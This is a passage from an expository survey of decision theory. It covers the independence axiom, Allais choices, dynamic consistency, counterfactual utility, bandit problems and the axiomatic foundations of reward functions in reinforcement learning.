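| After a white ball, considered alone | 1 | 0.958 |

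When an orange ball pays nothing, this agent prefers the plan of taking the gamble at 8:55, as long as it considers only the chances of each prize. At 9:05, with a white ball in hand, it prefers the certain million. Lotito describes three ways to deal with this conflict, each of which gives up one premise.

| Chooser | Plan at 8:55 | Choice after a white ball | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Gamble | Million | Dynamic consistency |
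| Sophisticated | Million | Million | Path equivalence |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | Forward-looking choice |

### Money pumps

A trader can exploit the myopic chooser so that it loses money whichever ball is drawn. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that defends violations of the axiom, describes how. Suppose the agent starts with a contract that pays a million after a white ball and nothing after an orange one. At 8:55 it pays the trader a dollar to replace the million with the gamble. If the ball is white, it pays another dollar to change back, and ends up with its original contract but two dollars poorer. If the ball is orange, both contracts pay nothing and it has lost one dollar.

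This doesn't show that every agent who violates independence loses money. The sophisticated chooser refuses the first trade because it foresees that after a white ball it would want the million back. The resolute chooser accepts the first trade and refuses the second. Both make the usual Allais choices between one-stage lotteries, but neither completes the cycle of trades. As the essay points out, satisfying all of Hammond's premises is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the pump. The pump is an argument for following through on one's plans or foreseeing that one won't. It supports independence only for people who already accept path equivalence and forward-looking choice.

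### Giving up path equivalence

The sophisticated chooser works backwards, first determining what it would choose after a white ball and then picking the best plan among those it would carry out. In the example, it plans to take the million, which gives it an 11 percent chance of a million. In a single draw, it would have turned down that same chance for a 10 percent chance of 5 million.

The recursive rules from the dispute over timing can justify this plan as well as predict it. If the agent replaces the gamble after a white ball with its value, 0.958, the plan to take the gamble is worth 0.0582 · 0.958 ≈ 0.0558 at 8:55. In a single draw, the same chance of 5 million is worth 0.0605. The agent values the two differently only because one has an extra stage.

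The drawback is that the agent may pay to have less freedom or less information. If it could commit at 8:55 and hear only the final result, it would accept a 9.7 percent chance of 5 million rather than keep the choice it would have after a white ball.

Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless think this is the best response for somebody with the Allais preference. Once the ball is white, the agent can avoid both risk and regret by securing a million, whatever an orange ball would have paid. If it cares about avoiding these, it should plan to take the million in both trees. In a single draw with an 89 percent chance of nothing, the agent can't secure a million, so it has no reason to treat that case the same way.

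They add that such a person should prefer to make the second Allais choice after the draw. That doesn't follow for everyone with the Allais preference. The rank-dependent agent also dislikes the gamble after a white ball but would rather choose before the draw.

### Giving up forward-looking choice

McClennen's resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it faced the later choice in isolation. It takes the gamble after a white ball because it planned to.

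Machina has a related defence, which Lotito considers substantially equivalent. Under Hammond's premise, the risk of an orange ball is irrelevant once the ball is white. Machina replies that the agent has already borne this risk, and that someone whose preferences don't separate one branch from another has no reason to forget it. At 9:05 such an agent still compares the complete lotteries, including the 89 percent. Their values are still 0.0605 and 0.0582, so the agent has no wish to change. Insisting that the agent look only ahead would assume the separability that the agent rejects.

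This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but the resulting behaviour is odd. Suppose two people with the same preferences have each drawn a white ball. An orange ball would have paid the first a million and the second nothing. Both now face the same choice between a sure million and the same gamble, yet the first takes the million and the second takes the gamble. Someone who has forgotten what an orange ball would have paid doesn't know what to choose. It is also unclear how far back the agent must look, since the draw may itself depend on earlier chances, such as the chance of being invited to play.

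Gul and Lantto proposed a weaker requirement. If every option at a later choice point was already available at the start, and one of them was the best option then, it must still be among the best. The agent can't be disappointed in such a case, because its favourite is still available, and it has no new options to be elated about. Given their other assumptions, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, meaning that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and preferences that satisfy it can account for many observed violations of expected utility.

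It is also equivalent to being able to plan for each event separately. Suppose two plans for getting to work are tied for best. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must be just as good.

The mother fails even the weaker requirement. Tossing the coin was her best option at the start. After heads, she could toss again and has no new options, yet she hands over the treat. Gul and Lantto reply that her case is more about fairness than risk, and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

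### What people do after a fair draw

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) put people in roughly the mother's position. In their opening illustration, 20 lottery tickets will decide which of two households wins a cash prize. Household A already holds the 10 red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and the subject divides the 10 blue ones. Most people give all 10 to household B, so that each has an even chance. The subject then learns that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again. Most people now split them equally.

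Under this pattern, household A has a 75 percent chance overall, with 50 percent from a red ticket and 25 percent from half of the blue ones. Subjects could have given A the same chance at the start by handing it five of the blue tickets.

If the subjects were myopic, those who had noticed their own habit of switching should have wanted to prevent it. About 40 percent of subjects strictly preferred a commitment, and about 30 percent strictly preferred to stay flexible. But the subjects most prone to switching tended to prefer flexibility, and commitment was most popular with those least likely to switch. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of them only wanted to avoid answering twice. When subjects had to write complete plans in advance, many gave all the blue tickets to B and added an instruction to split them evenly if a blue ticket won.

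Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable wish to apply a simple rule, roughly to treat people equally whenever chance has made them unequal. People with this attitude follow through on their plans, so they are dynamically consistent. But they violate path equivalence if outcomes are defined only by who wins, because they plan to split the blue tickets later but decline to give A the same 75 percent immediately.

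The mother in Machina's example sticks to the result of the toss. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) point out that concern for fair procedures creates the same inconsistencies as other departures from expected utility, and that resolute choice can remove them without a binding commitment.

### Writing the lost branch into the outcome

Instead of giving up a premise, one can describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after refusing a certain million may be a different outcome from simply getting nothing. Let r be the utility of the first and 0 the utility of the second, with 1 for a million and 1.15 for 5 million as before. The agent now maximizes expected utility over the new outcomes. It takes the risky option in the second Allais choice, since 0.10 · 1.15 = 0.115 is more than 0.11. It takes the safe option in the first choice if

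0.10 · 1.15 + 0.89 + 0.01r < 1, which means r < −0.5.

So the regret must be at least half as bad as a million is good. If the utility of 5 million were 1.5, r would have to be below −4.

This agent satisfies independence for the new outcomes. After a white ball, it can take a guaranteed million, so losing the gamble would bring regret whatever an orange ball would have paid. The agent therefore plans to take the million in both trees, and does so. It violates path equivalence in the same way as the sophisticated chooser if we record only the money, but if we also record the regret, the lotteries have different outcomes and the condition doesn't apply.

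The mother's outcomes can include the procedure, so "the daughter wins a fair toss" differs from "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her". The first may well be better, which explains why the mother tosses the coin once. If it lands heads, giving her daughter the treat completes the fair toss, and tossing again would spoil it.

John Broome argues for descriptions of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the desirability of a fully described option can't depend on what it is compared with. If the context changes how the agent sees the option, the description should include that change. His rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991) for when this is legitimate is that we should count two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

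Expected utility theory needs such a rule to limit how outcomes can be redescribed. Without one, somebody who took the safe option on weekdays and the risky one at weekends could satisfy the axioms by counting the day as part of the prize. Broome's rule blocks this, because the day of the week gives no reason to prefer one prize of a million dollars to another.

A drawback of the rule is that we have to know which preferences between outcomes are rational before we can tell whether someone has violated an axiom. People who agree that fairness is a reason can agree about the mother. In the Allais case, one person may think it reasonable to mind having refused a guaranteed million, while another thinks that winning nothing is the same outcome whether or not one refused the million. They will then disagree about whether the usual choices violate independence, and the axiom itself doesn't determine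 who is right.

Fuller descriptions also cause a technical problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. But no procedure can give "the daughter wins a fair toss" for certain, since a toss she was certain to win would not be fair. To apply the theorem, the mother would therefore have to rank lotteries that could never take place.

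### Chances as objects of value

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that an objective chance of getting something, as opposed to a degree of belief that one will get it, can be valuable in itself, and that each increase in the chance adds less value than the one before. If a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself, then giving each of two children a 50% chance is worth more in total than giving one child the treat for certain and the other no chance.

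For example, let a chance p of the treat be worth √p to a child. Giving the treat to one child outright is worth 1 + 0 = 1 in total, and a fair toss is worth √½ + √½, or about 1.41. Suppose the mother plans to toss again if the daughter wins the first toss, and to accept the second result. The daughter's chance is then ¼ and the son's is ¾, so the plan is worth about 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. She shouldn't toss again, because the plan as a whole favours the son even though the second toss looks fair by itself.

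A harder case adds a third child. The mother can give the whole treat to Ruth or toss a coin between Bob and Grace, which wastes a crumb of it. She may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. But once the coin has landed, the toss is no longer an option, and she seems to have a reason to give the treat to Ruth instead, since that would waste nothing.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the toss gave Bob and Grace each a real chance, which is a benefit the mother would take back if she ignored the result. So she has a reason to keep to her plan when the time comes, and can foresee that she will. If the outcomes record only who gets what, she violates forward-looking choice, because her reason lies in the past. If they also record the chances each child had, she satisfies it, at least formally. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think we need to decide between these descriptions, since she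 is dynamically consistent under both.

The same values give her a reason to avoid information. If someone has already tossed the coin but she hasn't yet decided which child gets the treat on heads, she should not look at the result. Once she knows it, she can no longer use that coin to give each child a chance.

This defence doesn't extend well to the Allais choices, as Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge. The mother's toss gave her children something she could later take away. The 89 orange balls leave nothing comparable behind, so Bradley and Stefánsson would give up path equivalence in the Allais case and forward-looking choice in the mother's case.

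Objective chances also fit awkwardly into an experienced history. If the mother tosses the coin in the kitchen and the children never hear about it, their experience is the same as if she had picked one of them without a toss.

### Utility that depends on what would have happened

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a systematic way to include unrealized results in utility. Suppose a physician chooses between a standard treatment (d = 0) and a new drug (d = 1). Each patient has two potential outcomes, y₀ under the standard treatment and y₁ under the drug, and the physician will observe only one of them. An ordinary utility depends on the decision and its actual result, while a counterfactual utility depends on d, y₀ and y₁.

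This makes it possible to count harm. In each of two hypothetical towns, every patient takes the drug and half survive. In the first town, the standard treatment would have saved exactly the same patients. In the second, the standard treatment would have saved exactly the patients who died, so the drug rescued half the patients and killed the other half. A physician who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will prefer what happened in the first town, though the same proportion survived in both.

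Critics had argued that such preferences are incoherent. Koch and colleagues reply that their coherence depends on what the preferences are about. They let the agent rank probability distributions over the decision, all potential outcomes, and the patient's characteristics, such as age. This ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if the agent maximizes the expected value of a counterfactual utility. Violations appear only when we look at the actual results alone.

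One criticism uses Russian roulette. An agent chooses between a 1/6 and a 1/7 risk of death, with a counterfactual utility that gives only half as much credit for being saved by the 1/7 option. If the two risks are independent, this agent prefers the 1/6 risk, which seems absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or demand bail. About 83 percent would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86 percent if bail were demanded. Bail would prevent rearrest for 14 percent and cause it for 12 percent. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. The utility function is the same in both cases, so whether it is sensible depends on the setting, not the axioms.

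Koch and colleagues also use a counterfactual utility to explain the version of the Allais paradox with 3,000 and 4,000 dollars. The agent's utility is the money it receives plus a term for regret or rejoicing,

1 − exp(−λ(own prize − prize forgone)),

where λ sets the strength of the feeling. With λ = 0.003 and independent lotteries, a certain 3,000 dollars is worth about 2,985 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,580, so the agent plays safe. In the choice between the smaller chances it prefers the 4,000 dollars, as most people do.

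The explanation relies on the lotteries being independent. If a single draw instead gives the agent a one-in-four chance of reaching the first choice, and nothing otherwise, the values of the smaller chances are very different.

| Lottery | Independent draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 4,000 dollars | −820 | 395 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 dollars | −23,664 | 746 |

With a shared draw, the agent prefers the 3,000 dollars in both choices and the paradox disappears. It also disappears with the 100 tickets, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options and so cause neither regret nor rejoicing. This kind of regret therefore can't explain why people make the usual choices when they see the prizes listed by ticket.

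Satisfying the axioms on the larger space also doesn't always protect an agent from losing money through a cycle of trades. Koch and colleagues consider three lotteries with equally likely prizes: a pays 2, 4 or 9, b pays 1, 6 or 8, and c pays 3, 5 or 7. An agent who wants the better chance of beating the alternative picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each time with a chance of 5/9. On the larger space this isn't a cycle, because "a when b was the alternative" and "a when c was the alternative" are different objects. But if the agent trades one pair at a time, it will pay to swap a for c, c for b, and b for a, ending with the lottery it started with and less money. It could avoid this loss by evaluating each lottery against the whole set from the start. Koch and colleagues show that this always makes its choices between the three transitive.

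### The axiom that removes what did not happen

Koch and colleagues need a fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, to return to ordinary utility. It applies to any two distributions in which the agent always makes the same decision, for patients with the same characteristics, and the actual result has the same probabilities. Under this axiom, the agent must be indifferent between the two distributions, however much the results of the other decisions differ, so the physician must be indifferent between the two towns.

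This is close to experience equivalence for a particular history. Suppose the experience map keeps the decision, its actual result and the patient's characteristics, and discards the other potential outcomes. Experience equivalence then requires indifference between lotteries that give these three things the same joint probabilities. The fifth axiom is weaker, because it applies only when the decision and the characteristics are fixed. Koch and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent given the first four axioms. This follows from independence, because we can split any distribution into parts with a fixed decision and fixed characteristics, replace each part with an equally good one, and recombine the parts.

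Without independence, an agent can satisfy the fifth axiom but violate experience equivalence. For example, it could ignore forgone results whenever its decision is certain and still care about them when it chooses by tossing a coin. Koch and colleagues also have a stronger version of their axiom, which leaves the decision out of the history, so that only the actual result counts. With a single result and no earlier dates, that version corresponds to path equivalence. None of their axioms concerns the timing of news, because their model has no dates. The axioms also differ from the irrelevance of unrealizable actions, which concerns what the agent would have done at points it can't reach.

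A third possibility lies between full counterfactual utility and ordinary utility. An agent may care about what each alternative decision would have produced but not about how these results are correlated within the same patient. Koch and colleagues call the corresponding axiom irrelevance of counterfactual correlation. It resembles date-by-date equivalence, with alternative decisions in place of dates, and it likewise makes the utility a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

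This axiom also marks the limit of what we can learn from data. In both towns, half of the patients survive with the drug and half would survive with the standard treatment. No trial can distinguish the towns, because each patient's result can be observed under only one treatment. Two of the researchers had already proved that the expected value of a counterfactual utility can always be recovered from data on actual results only if the utility is such a sum. A physician's preference for the first town may be coherent, but the physician can't tell which town is which without further assumptions about the drug.

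## What does the condition imply for plans and policies?

A physician sees what one treatment does for a patient, but never what the other treatment would have done. An investor who can back only one project at a time is in the same position in every period. Piermont and Teper study agents like these, who take one action in each period and see its result. The agent gets a payoff from the result and learns from it about later results. Economists call such problems exploration problems or bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine.

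### Two projects, one result at a time

Piermont and Teper compare two scenarios with projects a and b. In the first, the economy is high or low each period with equal probability, independently of other periods. Both projects succeed when it is high and fail when it is low. In the second, each project succeeds with probability one half, independently of the other project.

Suppose the agent plans to start with a, stay with it after a success and switch to b after a failure. Four histories are then possible over two periods: a succeeds twice, a succeeds and then fails, a fails and then b succeeds, or a fails and then b fails. Each has probability ¼ in both scenarios. The same is true of any other plan, because whichever project the agent picks next has an even chance of success, whatever has happened so far. If the experienced history contains only the agent's actions and their results, experience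 equivalence implies that any given plan is as good in one scenario as in the other, so the best plan is also the same.

The agent in this example has nothing to learn, but the result also holds when the agent can learn. Suppose conditions are permanently good or permanently bad, with equal chances, and each project succeeds 80 percent of the time in good conditions and 20 percent of the time in bad ones. After one success with a, the agent thinks conditions are good with probability 0.8, so b will succeed next time with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. Results from a are therefore informative about b. Whether the two projects tend to succeed in the same periods is still irrelevant, because the probability is 0.68 either way.

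Correlation between the projects would matter to an agent that could put half its money into each. If the projects were fully correlated, both would succeed or both would fail, while independent projects would often produce one success and one failure. Correlation would also matter to an agent that regrets backing project *a* in a period when project *b* would have done better.

### What choices can reveal about beliefs

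Piermont and Teper model a plan as a lottery over pairs (a, f), where a is the next action and f assigns a further plan to each possible result of a. They call two histories equivalent if the agent took the same actions and saw the same results in the same order. For example, suppose one agent planned to choose a for certain, while another tossed a coin to choose a on heads and b on tails. If the coin landed heads and a succeeded for both, their histories are equivalent. Equivalence doesn't depend on the coin or on what the plans specified for results that didn't occur.

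This equivalence follows from the axioms. One axiom is expected utility. Another says that if a coin decides between the continuations f and g, it can do so before or after the agent sees the result of a:

α(a, f) + (1 − α)(a, g) is as good as (a, αf + (1 − α)g).

Together, these imply that an agent has the same preferences over further plans after equivalent histories. The remaining axioms determine the form of a plan's value. One makes the agent neutral to correlation between dates when the plan involves no uncertainty about the projects, which rules out the correlation aversion that many people show in experiments. Another, proportionality, requires the agent to use the same probabilities for an action's immediate payments as for the continuations that depend on its results.

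Piermont and Teper prove that the axioms hold if and only if the agent values a plan p after a history h by

U_h(p) = E[u(x) + δU_h′(f(x))].

The expectation is over both the plan's lottery over pairs (a, f) and the result x of the action. The agent believes action a will have result x with probability μ_{h,a}(x), and h′ is the history after the agent sees that result. The function u gives the utility of a payment, and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

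The agent's choices between plans reveal δ, all the probabilities μ_{h,a}(x), and u up to its zero and unit. They do not reveal how likely the agent thinks a and b would both be to succeed together. An agent that believes the success of a and the success of b are fully correlated and one that believes they are independent have the same μ, so they rank all plans the same way.

An observer can still test whether the agent learns as a Bayesian with a fixed but unknown distribution of results would, by checking whether the agent gives the same probability to "a yields x, then b yields y" as to "b yields y, then a yields x". In the example with good and bad conditions, the probability that a succeeds and then b fails is ½ · 0.8 · 0.2 + ½ · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, the same as the probability that b fails and then a succeeds. Piermont and Teper prove that whenever an agent passes the general version of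 this test, exactly one Bayesian model with no simultaneous correlation fits its beliefs, though many models with correlation may fit them too. Two Bayesians could therefore watch the same results forever and agree in the end about each project, yet disagree about how often both would have succeeded together.

News from outside also doesn't affect how an agent ranks plans that can't respond to it. Suppose a firm gives a project a 60 percent chance of being good and expects a report that will raise this to 80 percent or lower it to 30 percent. The report must be favourable with probability 0.6, since 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6. If the plans on offer can't respond to the report, the firm ranks them as if no report were coming, so we can't tell from the ranking whether it expects one.

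The best plan can still be hard to find even when simultaneous correlation is ignored. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) describes the classical solution for projects that change only when the agent selects them, which is to calculate an index for each project separately and always pick the project with the highest index. In general, the projects can no longer be treated separately when results from one are informative about another, as in the example above.

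### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns a policy from numerical rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

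Pitis asked which preferences would justify this model, and objects to the obvious approach of starting with preferences over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) because a trajectory alone doesn't show the risks the agent took. Suppose a robot drives over an icy bridge and arrives safely. To judge the quality of its actions, we need to know how likely it was to slide into the river and what it would have done there. Neither matters if we judge only the outcome, and we can't determine from the trajectory which judgment to make.

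Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy for everything that may follow. All of a prospect's uncertainty is still unresolved, much as in a temporal lottery. Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the date or on what happened before the starting state. Four of the seven axioms are slightly modified von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the other three concern time.

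- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: as before, policies that generate identical processes are equally good.
- Dynamic consistency: once the agent has taken an action, it ranks the ways of continuing as it did before.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility of doing so settles towards a limit as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derives the following value for taking action a in state s and then following the policy Π:

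U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. The factor Γ works like a discount factor, but it can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering.

Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives the expected value of R₁ + Γ₁R₂ + Γ₁Γ₂R₃ + …. So the theory gives each trajectory a number, and two prospects with the same probabilities over trajectories are equally good. (Some infinite trajectories may have an infinite total, but only if they have probability zero.) Together, the axioms therefore imply experience equivalence for histories of states and actions, although only one of them is about identical processes. The danger on the bridge still affects a prospect's value through the trajectories on which the robot slides into the river, but it doesn't lower the value of the trajectory on which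 the robot arrives safely.

An example in Pitis shows why a fixed discount factor isn't enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several walks with jumps, and none of these utilities seems irrational. But if we fit a model with three states and any fixed discount factor to the high path and the walks with jumps, the model wrongly ranks the low path below the middle one. A Γ that varies with the action can fit all the utilities.

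A trajectory that stops early is also hard to judge because people may have different beliefs about what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One short trajectory goes left to the edge, and a longer one goes towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer trajectory, while someone who thinks the robot will reappear on the right prefers the short one, even though both want the same thing. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a partial trajectory by its rewards so far plus the person's estimate of the rewards to come. They prove that, under their axioms, this separates people's goals from their beliefs, even when the beliefs are wrong.

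### Three axioms about the past

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* starts from lotteries over finite trajectories, so experience equivalence holds from the beginning. The paper then shows what each of three further axioms adds to expected utility. Suppose an agent drives to town by the coast road or the motorway and then goes to a concert or a lecture. It prefers the coast road to the motorway and the concert to the lecture. If expected utility is the only requirement, it could still want the concert after the coast road and the lecture after the motorway.

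Memorylessness excludes this. If two futures start from the same state, the agent must rank them in the same way whatever trajectory led there, so it prefers the concert after either drive. The utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ then has the form

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

Because of the multiplier m, an agent can prefer each part of one plan to the corresponding part of another and still prefer the second plan as a whole. Suppose the coast road is worth 3 but is so tiring that whatever follows counts for only a fifth as much (m = 0.2), while the motorway is worth 2 and has a multiplier of 1. Suppose also that the concert is worth 10 and the lecture 8. The coast road followed by the concert is then worth 3 + 0.2 · 10 = 5, while the motorway followed by the lecture is worth 2 + 8 = 10.

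Additivity rules this out by making every multiplier equal to 1. It says that we can replace a past that two lotteries share, even if it occurs in only one branch of each, without changing the ranking of the lotteries. One consequence is that an even chance of both the drive and the concert, or neither, must be exactly as good as an even chance of the drive alone or the concert alone. In utilities, this means

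½[r + m · u(concert)] = ½r + ½u(concert),

so m = 1 if the concert has any value. The comparison has the same structure as the one between the all-or-nothing lottery and the one-of-each lottery, and additivity requires the same neutrality to correlation.

Path-obliviousness is the strongest of the three axioms. Let the lotteries L and M start from one state, and let L′ and M′ start from one state too, which may be different. Suppose L′ gives the same probabilities to final states as L does, and M′ the same as M. Then, for any lotteries N and K and any probability p,

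pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same is true with L′ and M′ in place of L and M.

Suppose a coast road and a motorway connect the same two places. Let L and M′ be the coast road, let M and L′ be the motorway, and let N and K be the same. Then the condition implies that the coast road is at least as good as the motorway if and only if the motorway is at least as good as the coast road. Since the agent can compare the two routes, it must be indifferent between them. The utility of a trajectory becomes φ(final state) − φ(first state) for some function φ, so it depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends. This suits chess, where the final position decides the result, better than gymnastics, where the movements themselves are judged.

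| Axiom added to expected utility | Utility | Consequence for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Rewards with multipliers | The concert is better after either drive |
| Additivity | Sum of rewards | Coast road and concert beat motorway and lecture |
| Path-obliviousness | Difference between final and first state | The two drives are equally good |

If we treat each step as an outcome, additivity implies date-by-date equivalence. Path-obliviousness implies final-outcome equivalence for lotteries that start from the same state. Memorylessness implies neither, because a multiplier at one step can change how much another step matters.

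### When can a reward express a preference?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out what preferences must be like for this to be true. Its histories contain observations and actions, and its agents may not see the full state of the world. It assumes that one policy is at least as good as another if, for every length from some point onwards, the agent finds the first policy's distribution over histories of that length at least as good as the second's.

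Two policies with the same distributions over paths at every length are therefore equally good, as they are under Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions. A designer who accepts only one of them violates the assumption. No reward can satisfy this designer, because both policies earn the same rewards.

With the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists in a weak sense. We can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any step t and any two lotteries A and B over histories, the agent must be indifferent between

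- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If γ(t) = 1, the chances are even. Suppose an agent has an even chance of either a good evening or a dull one, and an hour in a queue will come before one of them. The axiom says that it doesn't matter which. In general, the axiom says that the difference in utility between A and B shrinks by the factor γ(t) when t comes first. Together the five axioms hold if and only if the utility of histories satisfies

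u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Positive multipliers of any size would correspond to memorylessness, and multipliers that always equal 1 correspond to additivity.

An agent can judge policies by their histories and still violate independence, one of the other axioms. Suppose a delivery robot has to maximize its expected speed score while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. A steady plan scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, a fast plan 2 and −1, and a slow plan 0 and 1. The robot prefers the steady plan to the fast one because the fast one breaks the safety limit. If we mix each of these two plans equally with the slow plan, the steady mixture scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, and the fast mixture scores 1 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the robot now prefers the fast one, and this reversal violates independence. *Settling the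 Reward Hypothesis* uses an example of this kind to show that the theorem does not cover goals with constraints on expected scores.

The histories in the theorem can belong to the designer instead of the agent. A cleaning robot may not notice that it has broken a vase, while its owner does. Two policies can then be equivalent for the robot's history but not for the owner's, so the reward has to reflect what the owner sees.

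### A preference that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose a canteen serves an agent fish or meat for lunch, with equal probability. At dinner the agent chooses between fish and meat, and it wants one of each during the day. The histories (fish, meat) and (meat, fish) have utility 1, and the other two have utility 0. The agent maximizes expected utility over histories, so it satisfies both experience equivalence and independence.

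No Markov reward can represent these preferences if the latest step contains only the current meal. The reward for meat at dinner would have to be greater than the reward for fish after a fish lunch, but smaller after a meat lunch. A discount factor doesn't help, because it multiplies both dinner rewards by the same amount. The preference violates memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference, because what the agent had for lunch changes what it wants for dinner.

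The agent's policy needs a memory too. If the agent ignores lunch when choosing dinner, it gets one fish and one meat meal only half the time, whatever it chooses, but if it remembers lunch, it can get both every time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) notes more generally that some distributions over trajectories don't correspond to any Markov policy, and for this reason defines preferences over the distributions themselves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) avoids the problem with rewards by giving each complete trajectory a number, without assuming that the number is a sum of rewards for separate steps, so it can represent the wish for one meal of each kind.

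A Markov reward is enough if the designer only wants the agent to follow one particular policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The reward can be 1 for following the policy and −1 for any other action. But this reward may not rank the other policies as the designer would, and Markov rewards can't always pick out a set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, draw on this work to compare reward functions to sentences in a language. Two different reward functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences, just as two differently worded sentences can share a meaning. Some preferences, such as the one about meals, can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

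*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has a similar example with a penalty for variance. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a total of exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, and the agent has to remember what it received. The paper explains this by the fifth axiom. But a variance penalty also violates independence, because variance is not an average of numbers attached to separate histories. The meals example shows that an agent can need memory to act on its preferences even when independence holds.

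### How much does a policy have to remember?

A policy that remembers everything could handle any preference over histories, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Recent work looks for smaller records that are enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add to the state a number called the stock, which keeps track of past rewards. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to

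c′ = (c + r)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor. Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in terms of their weight relative to the next one. With γ = ½ and no initial stock, a first reward of 1 gives a stock of 2, because it counts as much as a reward of 2 at the next step.

In the meals example, fish gives a reward of 1 and meat gives 0, with no discounting. The agent wants its total to be 1, so its utility is −(total − 1)². After lunch, the stock is 1 if the agent had fish and 0 if it had meat, so a policy that depends only on the stock can choose the right dinner. Ávila Pires and colleagues used the same method to train a single agent to reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong, using the stock to specify the target score.

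These agents care about the whole probability distribution of the total reward, not just its mean. One possible objective is the average total reward over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 percent. This objective violates independence but satisfies a strong form of equivalence, because two policies with the same distribution of totals are equally good even if the rewards arrive in a different order.

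The stock is a useful record only when the goal concerns a total. Haskell instead derives the record from the agent's preferences. Two histories that end in the same physical state can share one memory if every plan the agent might follow next would be equally good after either, and if this stays true whenever the same further step is added to both. Haskell proves that the resulting memory is the smallest that lets the agent evaluate plans step by step.

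Suppose somebody wants to eat fish at least once in seven days and cares about nothing else in the diet. Six days of fish or meat can produce 2⁶ = 64 histories. On the seventh day, the person only has to remember whether any of the six meals was fish, so the 64 histories reduce to two memories. Histories that share a memory are interchangeable for planning, but this doesn't make all lotteries with the same paths equally good, since Haskell's recursive preferences can still depend on when news arrives.

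Observing a policy won't always reveal which record the agent uses. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies reward machines, which store some memory by moving between a few nodes and let the reward depend on the current node. Several machines can lead to the same choices after every history. The paper treats such machines as equivalent and looks for one with the fewest nodes.

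### Is choosing better than chance?

An agent that satisfies experience equivalence can have good reasons to choose its actions at random. Suppose the agent chooses both meals and wants fish at one and meat at the other, but can't remember lunch or tell lunch from dinner. Always choosing fish fails, and so does always choosing meat. Tossing a coin at each meal changes the probabilities of the histories, so the agent gets one of each half the time.

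Many reinforcement learning agents instead receive a bonus for the randomness itself. They use the softmax or Boltzmann rule, which gives action a a probability proportional to exp(βQₐ), where Qₐ is the action's value and β determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. The value of making the choice is then

V = (π₁Q₁ + … + πₙQₙ) + H(π)/β,

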